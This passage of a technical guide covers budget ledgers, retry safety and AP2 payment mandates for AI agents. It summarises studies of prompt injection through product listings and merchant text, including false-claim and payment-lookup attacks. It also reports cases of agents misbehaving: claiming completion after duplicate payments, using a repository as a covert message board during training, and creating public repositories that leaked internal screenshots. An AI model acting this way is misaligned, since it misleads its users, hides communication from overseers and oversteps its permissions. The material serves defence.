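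Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that an agent can't tell whether it is safe to retry a payment just by checking whether the first one went through, unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. The original request may be lost or merely late. Until a late request arrives, every check returns the same result as if the request were lost, so an agent that retries after a lost request will also retry after a late one and pay twice. If the original and the retry carry the same request number, they count as one payment.

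Li tested nine models in 25,930 simulated tasks, such as billing customers and publishing announcements. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases. Across the faults tested, allowing a request number on every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the company cannot rely on the agent to notice duplicates.

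The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused the numbers. In one set of tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries with the original number caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no number did. Both retries in which the agent made up a new number, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, also caused duplicates.

The broker should therefore create the number. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time window. That works for a retry within the same window, but a later one would get a new number, and two identical purchases that the company intended could get the same number. It seems safer to choose a random number once for each order and store it with the reservation.

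Many shop checkouts don't accept such a number. When paying by card, the broker can retry with the same single-use card, and Stripe should decline the retry if the first payment succeeded. Creating a new card for each retry would remove that protection.

Request numbers do not replace the ledger. Two different purchases have different numbers, and both can still spend the last $80.

### 63 recorded overruns

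*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents running up unwanted costs, mainly for calls to language models. Providers charge for these calls by the token, which here means a short piece of text rather than a credential.

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. These were the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a feature and five borderline cases.

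A second person rated the reports independently and agreed with Khan on 89% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was high at 0.84. However, both raters used labels such as "fixed bug" and "unfixed bug", which differ from the categories behind the count of 63, so their agreement does not directly confirm that count. They agreed least on which reports were only feature requests.

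The study cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for their reports of this problem and nobody counted the agents that stayed within budget. Khan also found relevant reports in 12 of 20 popular projects chosen without budget-related search terms. This suggests that the problem extends beyond the original sample, but only one person rated those reports, and a project with one complaint may have thousands of satisfied users.

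Of the 110 reports, 27 involved retry loops, the largest group. Another 22 involved costs that users could not see properly, 13 involved conversations that kept growing, 12 involved a missing or broken budget feature, and 11 involved several agents spending at once. These numbers are rough, because the raters agreed only moderately on causes (kappa 0.44) and some incidents had more than one cause. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, which makes up most of the study's recorded losses. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

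### Testing a shared counter

Khan also reproduced the problem of several agents spending at once. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units, but the software deliberately overestimated it at 31. Khan tested a counter that checked the budget before each call and recorded the cost afterwards, and compared it with three stricter designs, one of them at two budget sizes.

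| Design | Budget | Calls allowed | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| The same design in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 30 |

With the unlocked counter, all three agents passed the budget check before any had recorded a cost, so they spent 69 units. The lock prevented this by making each agent check the budget and reserve its units in one step.

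The other results of zero overspending are weaker evidence. The split budget of 60 gave each agent 20 units, less than the estimate, so that design stayed within budget by refusing all work. With 100 units, even the unlocked counter would not have overspent. The locked Rust version used a shorter prompt that cost only one unit per call, so it could not have overspent either. The 30 runs of each design were nearly identical because Khan set the model to give the same answers each time. The comparison shows how the fault works but not how often it occurs.

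The compiler for the programming language Rust can reject a program that copies a budget or uses it after giving it away. It rejected all three of Khan's attempts to write the faulty counter, which is useful protection against a programmer who forgets the lock. For a single agent making one call at a time, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates kept to the cap just as well.

### When the price comes afterwards

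A model provider calculates the price of a call after the model has answered, but the broker can work out a maximum beforehand from the length of the request and a limit on the length of the answer.

Suppose a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. For a request of 20,000 tokens with an answer of at most 4,000, the broker reserves $0.10 + $0.10 = $0.20. If the answer is 1,000 tokens, the actual cost is $0.125, and the broker returns $0.075 to the budget.

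Cloud servers need a time limit as well. If a server costs $0.50 an hour, the broker can reserve $12 for 24 hours, but $12 is the maximum only if something outside the agent shuts the server down on time.

Safe estimates can be much too high. Khan says the default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so some calls were overestimated far more than the typical one. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the estimate close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds per call. The excess returns to the budget after each call, so it matters most when many calls run at once or little money is left. In a test with a five-cent budget, Khan's software refused 18 of 40 tasks and finished with nearly a cent unspent.

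Hidden reasoning can make the estimate too low instead. Some models produce long reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for it without showing it. Khan puts this reasoning at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer and says the ordinary output limit does not cover it. If the model in the example produced 40,000 hidden tokens, they would add $1 to a call for which the broker had reserved 20 cents. The company should check whether its provider's output limit includes reasoning. If not, it should set the provider's separate reasoning limit, where there is one, and reserve enough to cover that too.

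The broker also depends on the provider to report usage correctly. A cancelled answer, for example, may never produce a final usage figure. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of what it charged, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the ledger with the actual bill after every three calls cut the average overrun to 23%. The company should make this comparison regularly, although real bills may not arrive as often as every three calls.

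### Budgets that a retry cannot renew

A correct ledger can still allow too much spending if the agent can get a new budget. If each attempt at report 12 comes with $5 for model calls, an attacker who makes the agent fail ten times can cost the company $50.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents an agent from getting a second ordinary budget for a subtask by retrying, restarting, changing its identity or renaming the subtask. Before the agent starts, trusted software divides the job into a fixed set of subtasks, each of which can receive an ordinary budget only once. Interrupted work can continue only with money from a separate recovery pool. All subtasks share this pool, which is never refilled, and a fixed number of recovery attempts.

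They tested the system on customer-service and similar tasks with three attacks designed to waste tokens. Its benefit varied greatly:

- When tools returned huge amounts of useless text, it cut token use by 77% at the strongest setting, while the share of completed tasks fell by three percentage points.
- When useless text accumulated in the conversation, it cut token use by 23%, but completed tasks fell from 57% to 43%.
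- When tools kept returning false errors, it saved only 5%, and completed tasks rose from 43% to 48%.

Under the three attacks, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool, but only 21% to 31% without it. The comparison agent had no token budget, so the tests don't show how much better this system is than a simple cap on the whole job.

The example company could attach each budget to the bug report's number in its own queue, so that a second session on report 12 could spend only what the first had left. The monthly cap still has to cover all the reports together.

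Giving part of a budget to a helper agent creates another way to overspend. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that subtracts the helper's share from the parent agent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 could give a helper −$50 and be left with $150. Checking that the budgets summed to the cap would not have caught the mistake, because 150 − 50 is still 100. That version also let agents keep running after they had exhausted their dollar budget. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults.

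The ledger therefore has to reject negative amounts as well as check the sum. The one in *TrustBound* (2026) does this before it writes anything, and also rejects fractions and numbers too large for its database. Money is easiest to count in whole units, such as cents, or thousandths of a cent for model calls.

Taking money back from a helper needs the same care as handling a timeout. In *TrustBound*, if a helper has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget, cancelling its permission does not make the $300 available again, because the helper may already have spent it.

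### Where to enforce the budget

| Place | Spending it can count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | Each task and agent in that program | A bug, or an agent that can change the program, may bypass it |
| A proxy, such as the broker | All calls that go through it, from every agent | It misses other routes and has to estimate some prices |
| The provider | Everything charged to the account, even with a stolen key | It may act late, and it covers only that provider |

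Moving the counter outside the agent does not help if the counter checks spending at the wrong time. Khan tested budget controls in several popular tools, including the LiteLLM gateway. In the configuration tested, the gateway checked spending only after each call and went over budget in all 30 runs. Tools that limited the number of steps also failed, because the price of a step varies.

Khan considers providers' limits the strongest where they apply, because no program on the customer's side can bypass them. However, they often take effect more slowly than a ledger. OpenAI's *spend limits* explains that the company rejects requests once an organisation or project reaches its hard limit, but that spending can go slightly over because enforcement is not instantaneous. An alert only sends a message and doesn't stop the spending. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini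 API costs* says that its project caps have a delay of about ten minutes and that the customer must pay for any excess. An agent spending $720 an hour would spend another $120 in that time.

A provider's cap may also lift by itself. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the blocked service resumes at the start of the next budget period, usually the first of the month. If nobody has fixed the agent by then, it can start spending again.

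The company should keep the main ledger in the broker, which can refuse a call before the money is spent, and set the provider's cap slightly above the broker's limit. The provider's cap would rarely interrupt normal work, but it would still limit the bill if somebody stole the key and used it outside the broker.

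## Authorising purchases with signed mandates

Suppose a bug report leads the agent to buy the worthless $480 library, even though the company's spending limits and ledger both work. The price is under the $500 limit, the monthly total is under the $2,000 limit, and the ledger is correct, but none of these checks compares the purchase with what an employee asked for.

A mandate is a signed record of what a user allows an agent to buy or pay. If the record names a shop and a product, other companies in the payment chain can refuse anything else. Google announced a system of such records, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while its user is away.

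### Who does what in AP2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase. Here, it is the company's agent.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user a mandate and asks for consent, such as a wallet app on an employee's phone.
- The credential provider manages the user's payment methods and issues a token for each purchase. A digital wallet could do this.
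- The merchant supplies the cart and fulfils the order.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment, after checking that the token is for this cart.

Under AP2, the shopping agent is expected to use a language model, and the trusted surface must not use one. The other three roles may use one, but every check has to run in ordinary code with predictable results.

One company can fill several roles. For example, the agent's maker might build the trusted surface into its own app and sign mandates on the user's behalf. That is simpler than using a separate wallet, but the user then depends on the maker to keep its signing key away from the model.

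### Checkout mandates and payment mandates

AP2 uses separate mandates for what the user buys and how the user pays. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant, and the payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. The merchant therefore does not need to know the user's budget, which it might try to use up, and the credential provider does not need to know what the user is buying.

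Both mandates can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a future purchase, while a closed one covers a single exact purchase.

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Permitted shops and products | One exact cart |
| Payment mandate | Permitted payees, amounts, payment methods and dates | One exact payment |

A shared hash ties the payment to the cart. The merchant writes out the final cart and signs it, producing a document *J*. The agent's software then calculates

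*h* = H(*J*),

where H is a hash function, and puts *h* in both closed mandates. The checkout mandate calls it `checkout_hash` and the payment mandate calls it `transaction_id`. If an attacker takes a payment mandate for a $300 licence and attaches it to a different cart, that cart has a different hash and the payment processor should refuse it.

The wallet receives *h* but not *J*. If *J* contained only a product and a price, the wallet could hash likely carts until one matched *h* and so learn what the customer had bought. AP2 therefore requires the merchant to use a signing method that adds randomness.

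### Buying with the employee present

Suppose an employee asks the agent for a $300 licence for a code editor and stays to approve the purchase:

1. The agent fills a cart at the shop, and the shop signs it.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and picks one.
3. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and sends both to the trusted surface.
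4. The trusted surface shows the employee the purchase. The employee approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the cart it signed and asks its payment processor to take the money.
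7. The processor checks that the token is for this cart. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

As in SUDP, a person approves one exact action and the signature is useless for any other.

### Buying while the employee is away

An agent that works overnight needs open mandates, which the employee signs before leaving:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Each contains the agent's public key, so that nobody without the matching private key can use it.
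2. The employee reviews the limits on the trusted surface and approves them. The trusted surface signs the mandates, and the employee leaves.
3. Later, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs it.
4. The agent's software creates closed mandates for that cart and signs them with the agent's private key. Each one includes a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, and the shop receives the open and closed checkout mandates. Both check the signatures and compare the purchase with the employee's limits.
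6. If everything matches, payment continues as before.

A shop or wallet that does not recognise one of the limits must treat the purchase as failing that limit. It can also return an error prompting the employee to come back and approve the exact cart.

Anyone who can sign with the agent's private key can buy whatever the open mandates allow. The company should therefore keep that key in its broker, which can check each closed mandate before signing it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests a similar arrangement, in which the model calls a tool and ordinary code does the checking.

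### A mandate for the example company

Suppose the company lets its agent buy from one supplier, Tool Shop, throughout January 2027. A simplified open payment mandate might look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [
        { "id": "toolshop", "name": "Tool Shop",
          "website": "https://toolshop.example" }
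      ] },
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 50000 },
    { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
      "frequency": "ON_DEMAND", "max_occurrences": 10 },
    { "type": "payment.budget",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 2000.00 },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the open checkout mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the agent's public key" },
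  "iat": 1798761600,
  "exp": 1801440000
}
```

The agent may pay only Tool Shop, up to $500 at a time, at most ten times and up to $2,000 in total. The last two numbers are the start and end of January in the format computers use for dates. The credential provider would respond to the agent's payments as follows:

| Attempted payment | Result |
|---|---|
| $300 to Tool Shop | Accepted |
| $480 to the attacker's shop | Refused, because the shop is not on the list |
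| $520 to Tool Shop | Refused, because it exceeds $500 |
| $500 to Tool Shop, after four others of $500 | Refused, because the total would exceed $2,000 |
| $480 to Tool Shop for a useless product | Accepted |

Only the checkout mandate can prevent the last purchase, by listing the acceptable products and quantities. This works well when the employee already knows what to buy, but badly for a month of varied purchases, because version 0.2 requires each cart to match the whole list, so one list cannot be split across several carts.

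The merchant also checks the product list, because the wallet sees only the hash of the cart. A dishonest merchant could therefore skip this check and still get paid, although the signed records would later show the mismatch. The list of payees protects better against an attacker who owns a shop, because the wallet enforces it.

AP2's rules give the amount limit in cents, so 50000 means $500, but one of its examples uses 100.50. The example budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. Software that read 50000 as dollars would allow payments of up to 100 times the intended limit. The company should therefore test each limit with a payment slightly above it before relying on it.

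The budget covers everything the agent buys under one mandate and does not reset monthly, so the company has to sign a new mandate each month. If two mandates are valid at once, the agent can spend both budgets.

Two simultaneous payments could cause the race described in the previous section. Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to release a second closed mandate under the same open mandate until the first has been rejected, unless the open mandate permits repeated purchases. Wallets and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates but do not have to. The company should therefore reserve the money in its own ledger before the broker signs anything.

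The company still needs its card limits because many shops may not accept mandates. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping by AI agents that works with AP2, mandates apply only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

### Limiting the damage from prompt injection

AP2's documentation assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It does not claim that mandates prevent an agent from misbehaving. If an injected instruction leads the agent to choose a bad product, the signed limits are supposed to keep the worst possible damage "strictly bounded".

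With the sample mandate, an attacker who controlled the agent could waste $2,000, but all of it would go to Tool Shop, so an attacker with no connection to the shop would gain little. This is an improvement over a card that works at any software shop.

But a mandate cannot limit harm from actions it doesn't cover, and the person or program that sets a limit may set it badly. Three studies published in 2026 tested how much these weaknesses matter.

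### Early tests of version 0.1

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta published the first of these studies, *Whispers of Wealth*, in January 2026. They built a shopping system on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, following AP2's design for purchases with the user present. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) identifies the AP2 version tested as 0.1.

In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes. When the researchers hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without them. In six trials, the result clearly contradicted the user's request. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the instructions may have made less difference.

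The researchers also played a malicious user who tried to get other customers' data from the agent. They succeeded in two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

The ranking test did not measure whether anyone bought the promoted shoes. A user who was present would still have seen the cart before approving it, and might have noticed the wrong brand.

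### Three attacks on version 0.2

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger study, published in September. They tested Google's sample software for AP2 v0.2.0, in the form meant for users who are present. The attacker was a merchant who controlled the text and order of its product listings and the contents of any cart it signed. The attacks came through the listing text. The researchers first used the sample software's default small Gemini models, or the successor that Google is moving it to.

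| What the merchant's text changes | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looks up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| The contents or price of the signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Which product the agent recommends | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

The first two rates come from the last of three rounds of rewording. With the original wording, the lookup attack worked 32% of the time and the cart attack 14%. The table therefore shows what a patient attacker could achieve against an unprotected system, not how often a typical attempt would succeed. The recommendation attack worked only 23.3% of the time on the older model.

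The lookup and cart attacks give the agent instructions, which developers can train a model to ignore. The recommendation attack instead puts a false claim in the listing, for example that a cheaper product is no longer available, from which the agent concludes that it should buy a more expensive one. The resulting cart accurately describes a real product at its advertised price, so every signature and hash is correct.

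This attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, with success rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. More capable models were not reliably more resistant, since the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against two of Google's larger Pro models. It succeeded in 41.1% of trials against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but in only 1.2% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, because Claude usually checked the claim with the merchant, declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand or suggested another option.

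Louck and colleagues conclude that Google cannot rely on the model for protection, because Google does not control which models other companies use. The example company chooses its own model, so it should test that model with false claims about products as well as hidden instructions, and repeat the test when the model changes.

The problem also occurs outside AP2. In two unrelated agent systems, the same kind of claim changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials, and the choice never changed without the claim. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted the same claim in all 12 trials when it read it on a web page. The samples are small, but an agent that shops for a company gets nearly all its product information from web pages.

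### The lookup that happens before any mandate

To look up a customer's payment methods, the agent sends the customer's email address to the credential provider. In the lookup attack, a listing can lead the agent to send another customer's email address instead. The provider in the sample software still answers, and the other customer's details enter the agent's conversation.

Mandates cannot prevent this leak because the agent looks up payment methods before anyone has signed a mandate for the purchase, so there are no limits to check the request against. If the purchase never goes ahead, a mandate may never be signed, but the information has already leaked.

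The leaked details are labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers, so a thief could not spend money with them alone. They still reveal private information and could make a fraudulent message more convincing.

An ordinary access check would stop the leak. The credential provider should identify the customer from the login session and ignore any address the agent supplies. The 90% measures how often a model makes the bad request, and a provider with this check would refuse it every time. Google accepted the leak as a bug of moderate severity and was working on a fix when the paper came out.

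### How much the signed limits would have stopped

The sample agent for users who are present leaves the limits in its mandates empty. The user's approval of the exact cart partly makes up for this, but the user sees only the product the agent chose, and may not know that the agent passed over a cheaper one because of a false claim.

Google's sample agent for absent users does set a list of payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues took recorded results of successful attacks on 27 models and ran AP2's own checks for these two limits on them:

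| Result of the attack | Stopped by the limits? |
|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker (634 cases) | All, by the list of payees |
| Price raised at checkout (534) | All, if the maximum is the advertised price |
| More expensive product chosen (567) | All, if the maximum is tight; not if it is generous |
| Unwanted item added without changing the total (597) | None |

This is good evidence for AP2's claim about bounded damage, because the limits stopped every attack that violated them. However, the researchers did not repeat the attacks on a live agent with limits, and an attacker facing limits might adapt, for example by choosing a price just below the maximum.

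### A defence that checks the cart

Louck and colleagues also built a defence called A-VIP, which treats the user's signed request as a capability and checks each step towards payment against it. It handles the three attacks differently.

To counter the lookup attack, A-VIP does not let the agent choose the customer. The agent sends a session number, and the credential provider identifies the customer from the login. The provider returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant, and expires after a few minutes. A program that explored every possible state of a small model found no way to break these rules, but the model did not cover flaws in the cryptography.

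To stop changes to the cart, A-VIP records each product listing when the agent sees it. Later, it checks that:

- every item in the cart appeared in a listing, at the same price
- the quantity is no more than the user requested
- the total equals the sum of the items
- the payment goes to the merchant that showed the product.

These checks are simple arithmetic and comparisons, so rewording the listing does not get around them. They rejected all seven kinds of altered cart tested. Taxes, delivery charges and discounts can pass if the merchant listed them separately or the user approved them.

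The record of the listing has to be accurate, though. The researchers assume an honest shopping agent, whereas AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The company should have the broker or other ordinary software record the listing directly from the shop, so the model cannot change it.

A-VIP cannot block the recommendation attack, because nothing in the cart is wrong. Its cart checks accepted all 68 carts that the attack had influenced. A-VIP also compares the chosen product with the cheapest one that fits the request and asks the user to confirm the extra cost. This comparison flagged all 68 carts, but the user still has to decide, and people in Yan's experiment approved many unwanted actions even when the software asked them first.

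The prompts also interrupt legitimate purchases. In a test of 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, A-VIP asked for confirmation in all 16 that stated no budget and in none of the eight that did. A stated budget counts as permission to spend that much, so the software does not need to ask.

Louck and colleagues seem too optimistic when they say a budget removes these unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. Suppose an employee needs a tool that costs $300, and a false claim leads the agent to choose one for $480. With no budget, A-VIP shows a prompt about the extra $180. With a budget of $320, AP2's amount limit blocks the purchase. With a budget of $500, the purchase goes through without a prompt. The company should therefore set each budget close to the expected price instead of copying its $500 card limit into every mandate.

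A-VIP also does not detect a worse product at the same price or an unwanted accessory that the merchant sells as part of a single item. It adds only about 20 milliseconds to a typical purchase, but credential providers and payment processors would have to change their software to support the new tokens.

### When the limits themselves are wrong

In a study that appeared in August, Aviv and colleagues looked for weaknesses across all of version 0.2. They listed 48 threats and rated eight of them high. They found no complete public installation of AP2, so they built their own and demonstrated five attacks that together covered those eight threats.

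The most important demonstration uses an open mandate. A user asks the agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest merchant claims in its terms that the purchase might need up to $80, and its price tool doesn't identify who will receive the money. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no list of payees. A second agent is supposed to catch such changes, but a recent update loosened its instructions, and it accepts the merchant's explanation. The trusted surface describes the extra $30 as room for checkout costs, and the user approves.

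The merchant then charges $80. Every signature is valid and the price is within the signed limit. AP2 caps the damage at that limit, as designed, but the merchant helped set it.

The researchers recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, reject any maximum above the user's own limit, and require explicit approval for a mandate with no list of payees. Because the example company's limits are the same every month, its broker can also fill in the amounts and payees from the company's policy, so nothing in a product listing affects them.

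The other four demonstrations depend on mistakes elsewhere in the system:

- A rival merchant's tool, with a name similar to the real one, collected details of other shops' transactions. The rival then used them to call functions reserved for the credential provider.
- A credential provider that served several shops gave one of them a payment token belonging to another shop's customer.
- A lookalike address led an agent to use version 0.1, which lacks the newer protection against repeated payments.
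- A fraudster with a stolen card wrote a low risk score into the payment data, and the provider skipped an extra identity check.

Each attack worked because the researchers' installation had the weakness it required. The demonstrations show that AP2's signatures do not make up for such mistakes, but they do not show how common the mistakes are in real systems.

The ratings are also less precise than they look. Each is the average of a standard severity score and a score for features of agents, such as autonomy and use of tools, reduced by 3% because nobody has yet seen the attack in real use. For the threat of a merchant's text influencing a mandate before anyone signs it, the two scores were 8.3 and 6.5, which gives

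0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 ≈ 7.2.

A rating from 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high. One researcher assigned the original ratings. Eight other people then rated a sample of 25 threats and reached the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. This shows that people can apply the method consistently, but not that it predicts which attacks will cost the most money.

The researchers also wrote a scanner that searches AP2 software for these threats. On their own installation, it found 14 of the 18 threats it should have detected. A company could use it to look for mistakes, but a clean result would not prove that the software is safe.

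### Mandates as evidence in a dispute

If an employee complains about a purchase, the mandates and receipts can show what the employee approved, what the shop offered and what the wallet paid for. These records could help resolve whether an agent's mistaken payment counts as authorised, which is still an open question. But AP2 leaves the rules for deciding disputes to others, and the evidence may hurt the customer. In the camera example, the records would show that the user approved $80.

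Mastercard and Google have developed another system, Verifiable Intent, which focuses more on evidence. Mastercard describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, which consumers, merchants and card issuers can rely on. It is designed to fit with AP2 but can also work with other protocols.

According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, the record combines the user's verified identity, the instructions given to the agent and the resulting transaction. The user has to confirm their intent with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, before the agent can complete a purchase.

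Louck and colleagues classify Verifiable Intent as a way to settle disputes rather than prevent bad purchases. That may be slightly unfair, because according to The Paypers, merchants can use the record of an autonomous purchase to decide whether to ask for further confirmation before completing it. But if the instruction was "buy a library that fixes this bug", the merchant cannot tell from a correct signature whether the $480 library fixes the bug.

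Both systems are at an early stage. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is a draft, version 0.1, and Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay, its service for agents' purchases. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, where two working groups, on agent authentication and payments, will continue to develop it. Mastercard is also contributing to the payments group's work on using signed digital credentials to identify agents and their users, so the two designs may become more similar.

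A company that adopts AP2 now should expect to update its software as the standard changes. Each mandate includes a format identifier, such as `mandate.payment.open.1`, and software must accept only the exact formats it supports. An incompatible new format would get a new number, so an outdated wallet should reject the mandate instead of misreading its limits.

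## What the broker cannot see after the call

A signed mandate can prove that the agent bought a $300 licence from Tool Shop, but not that the software works or what it does with the company's data after an employee installs it. Similarly, the broker sees only the requests and replies that pass through it during a call. It cannot see downstream use, which is what happens afterwards to the data, tokens, goods or money. The company has to limit that use beforehand or find out about it in some other way.

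### Five gaps in the record

When the agent reads a file from GitHub through the broker, the broker sees the request and the file. The contents then enter the model's conversation, and perhaps its long-term memory. The broker sees any later message the agent sends through it, but cannot see whether the message draws on the file. It also cannot see the agent showing the contents in a chat window.

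A permitted service may also pass data on. When the agent posts a comment on a GitHub issue, the broker sees only the request and GitHub's confirmation. GitHub can then email the comment to everyone who follows the issue and send copies to other software connected to the repository. Deleting the comment later does not recall the emails.

When the broker mints a token for the agent, it can record when it issued the token, what the token permits and when it expires, but not the calls the agent makes with it. Hartman's log format has an entry type for the use of a credential, but for a minted token the broker could fill in that entry only from the service's records. A temporary download link in a service's reply creates a similar gap, because anyone with the link can fetch the file without going through the broker.

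A call can also start other actions. The policy for report 12 lets the agent open a pull request. That may start the company's automated tests, which may run with their own credentials. The broker sees the pull request but not what the tests do. Hartman also warns about agents whose permissions are harmless separately but not together. For example, one agent might read private files while another posts public comments, and messages between them might not pass through the broker.

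Even a message that passes through the broker can look like ordinary work. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, while searching for missing files during training, used an internal software repository as a message board. A broker would have logged these messages as writes to a repository.

For a purchase, the broker sees the order, the price and the payee, but not whether the product arrives, whether a free trial turns into a subscription, or what the company agreed to in the seller's terms.

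### A private file in a permitted comment

Suppose the company keeps a customer list in a second, private repository and lets the agent read the list to check which version of the software a customer has. The customer who filed report 12 asks whether anyone else has the same problem. The agent reads the list and replies in public, naming two other customers who run the same version.

The broker's log for that night might include these entries:

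| Time | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:06 | GET `/repos/acme/shop/issues/12` | Allowed |
| 02:14:40 | GET `/repos/acme/accounts/contents/customers.csv` | Allowed |
| 02:31:12 | POST `/repos/acme/shop/issues/12/comments` | Allowed |

Each request matches a row in the policy. The agent has a good reason to read the list, and the comment is a single text field within the length limit. Hartman's format gives related entries a shared number, so an employee could easily see that the same agent made both calls. But the agent reads the list and then posts a comment for most reports, so the combination looks normal too.

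The log also lacks the evidence, because Hartman's entries contain a fingerprint of each request but not its text or the reply. The company could log the full text, but the log would then hold another copy of the customer list. A search for exact matches would find the two names in this comment but miss a comment that mentioned "a dental practice in Leeds" instead.

### Screenshots that agents made public

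Agents have leaked data on a large scale through authorised access. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers' AI agents had put in public GitHub repositories. The images came from over 300 organisations, including a leading AI lab and one of the world's largest technology companies.

Each case that Glow investigated began with a developer asking an agent to show that a visual change worked. Reviewers needed pictures from before and after the change, but GitHub's upload feature for reviews worked in a web browser and the agents worked from a command line. Some agents put the pictures in a public repository instead. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the pictures showed a utility company's billing records.

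Glow describes agents that had permission to use GitHub and were trying to finish the job, with no need for an attacker or a stolen key. In a test on a copy of the game Minesweeper, an agent running Claude Opus 5 reasoned that reviewers would be unable to see images from the private repository, so it created a public one. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week, and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

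Security teams missed the leaks partly because they searched the company's GitHub organisation, while in 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. Another reason is that automated scanners search text, not images.

The harm is hard to judge from the number of images alone. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) reports that Glow has not said whether outsiders downloaded them, or how it found and counted them. On 1 September, GitHub added a way to attach files from the command line, which should remove the agents' reason for the workaround.

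A broker that checked only the host name would have allowed all of this, because every request went to GitHub with valid authority. It also would have had no earlier read to compare with the upload, because the agents took the screenshots on the developers' own machines. The example company's stricter policy has no row for creating a repository, and its token does not cover employees' personal accounts. But the agent could still do the same thing if it found an employee's login on its machine and could reach GitHub directly.

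Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) quotes the researchers' advice that the security team configure agents so that they cannot work unattended. That would rule out using an agent to fix bugs overnight.

There is little research on this kind of mistake. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found only one that measured how often agents take harmless-looking actions nobody requested. The rate reached 17.1% under realistic instructions. None of the papers on access control addressed the problem.

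### Comparing the service's log with the broker's

The comparison with GitHub's records that Hartman recommends might produce these results:

| Broker's log | GitHub's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One comment | The same comment | The agent used the broker |
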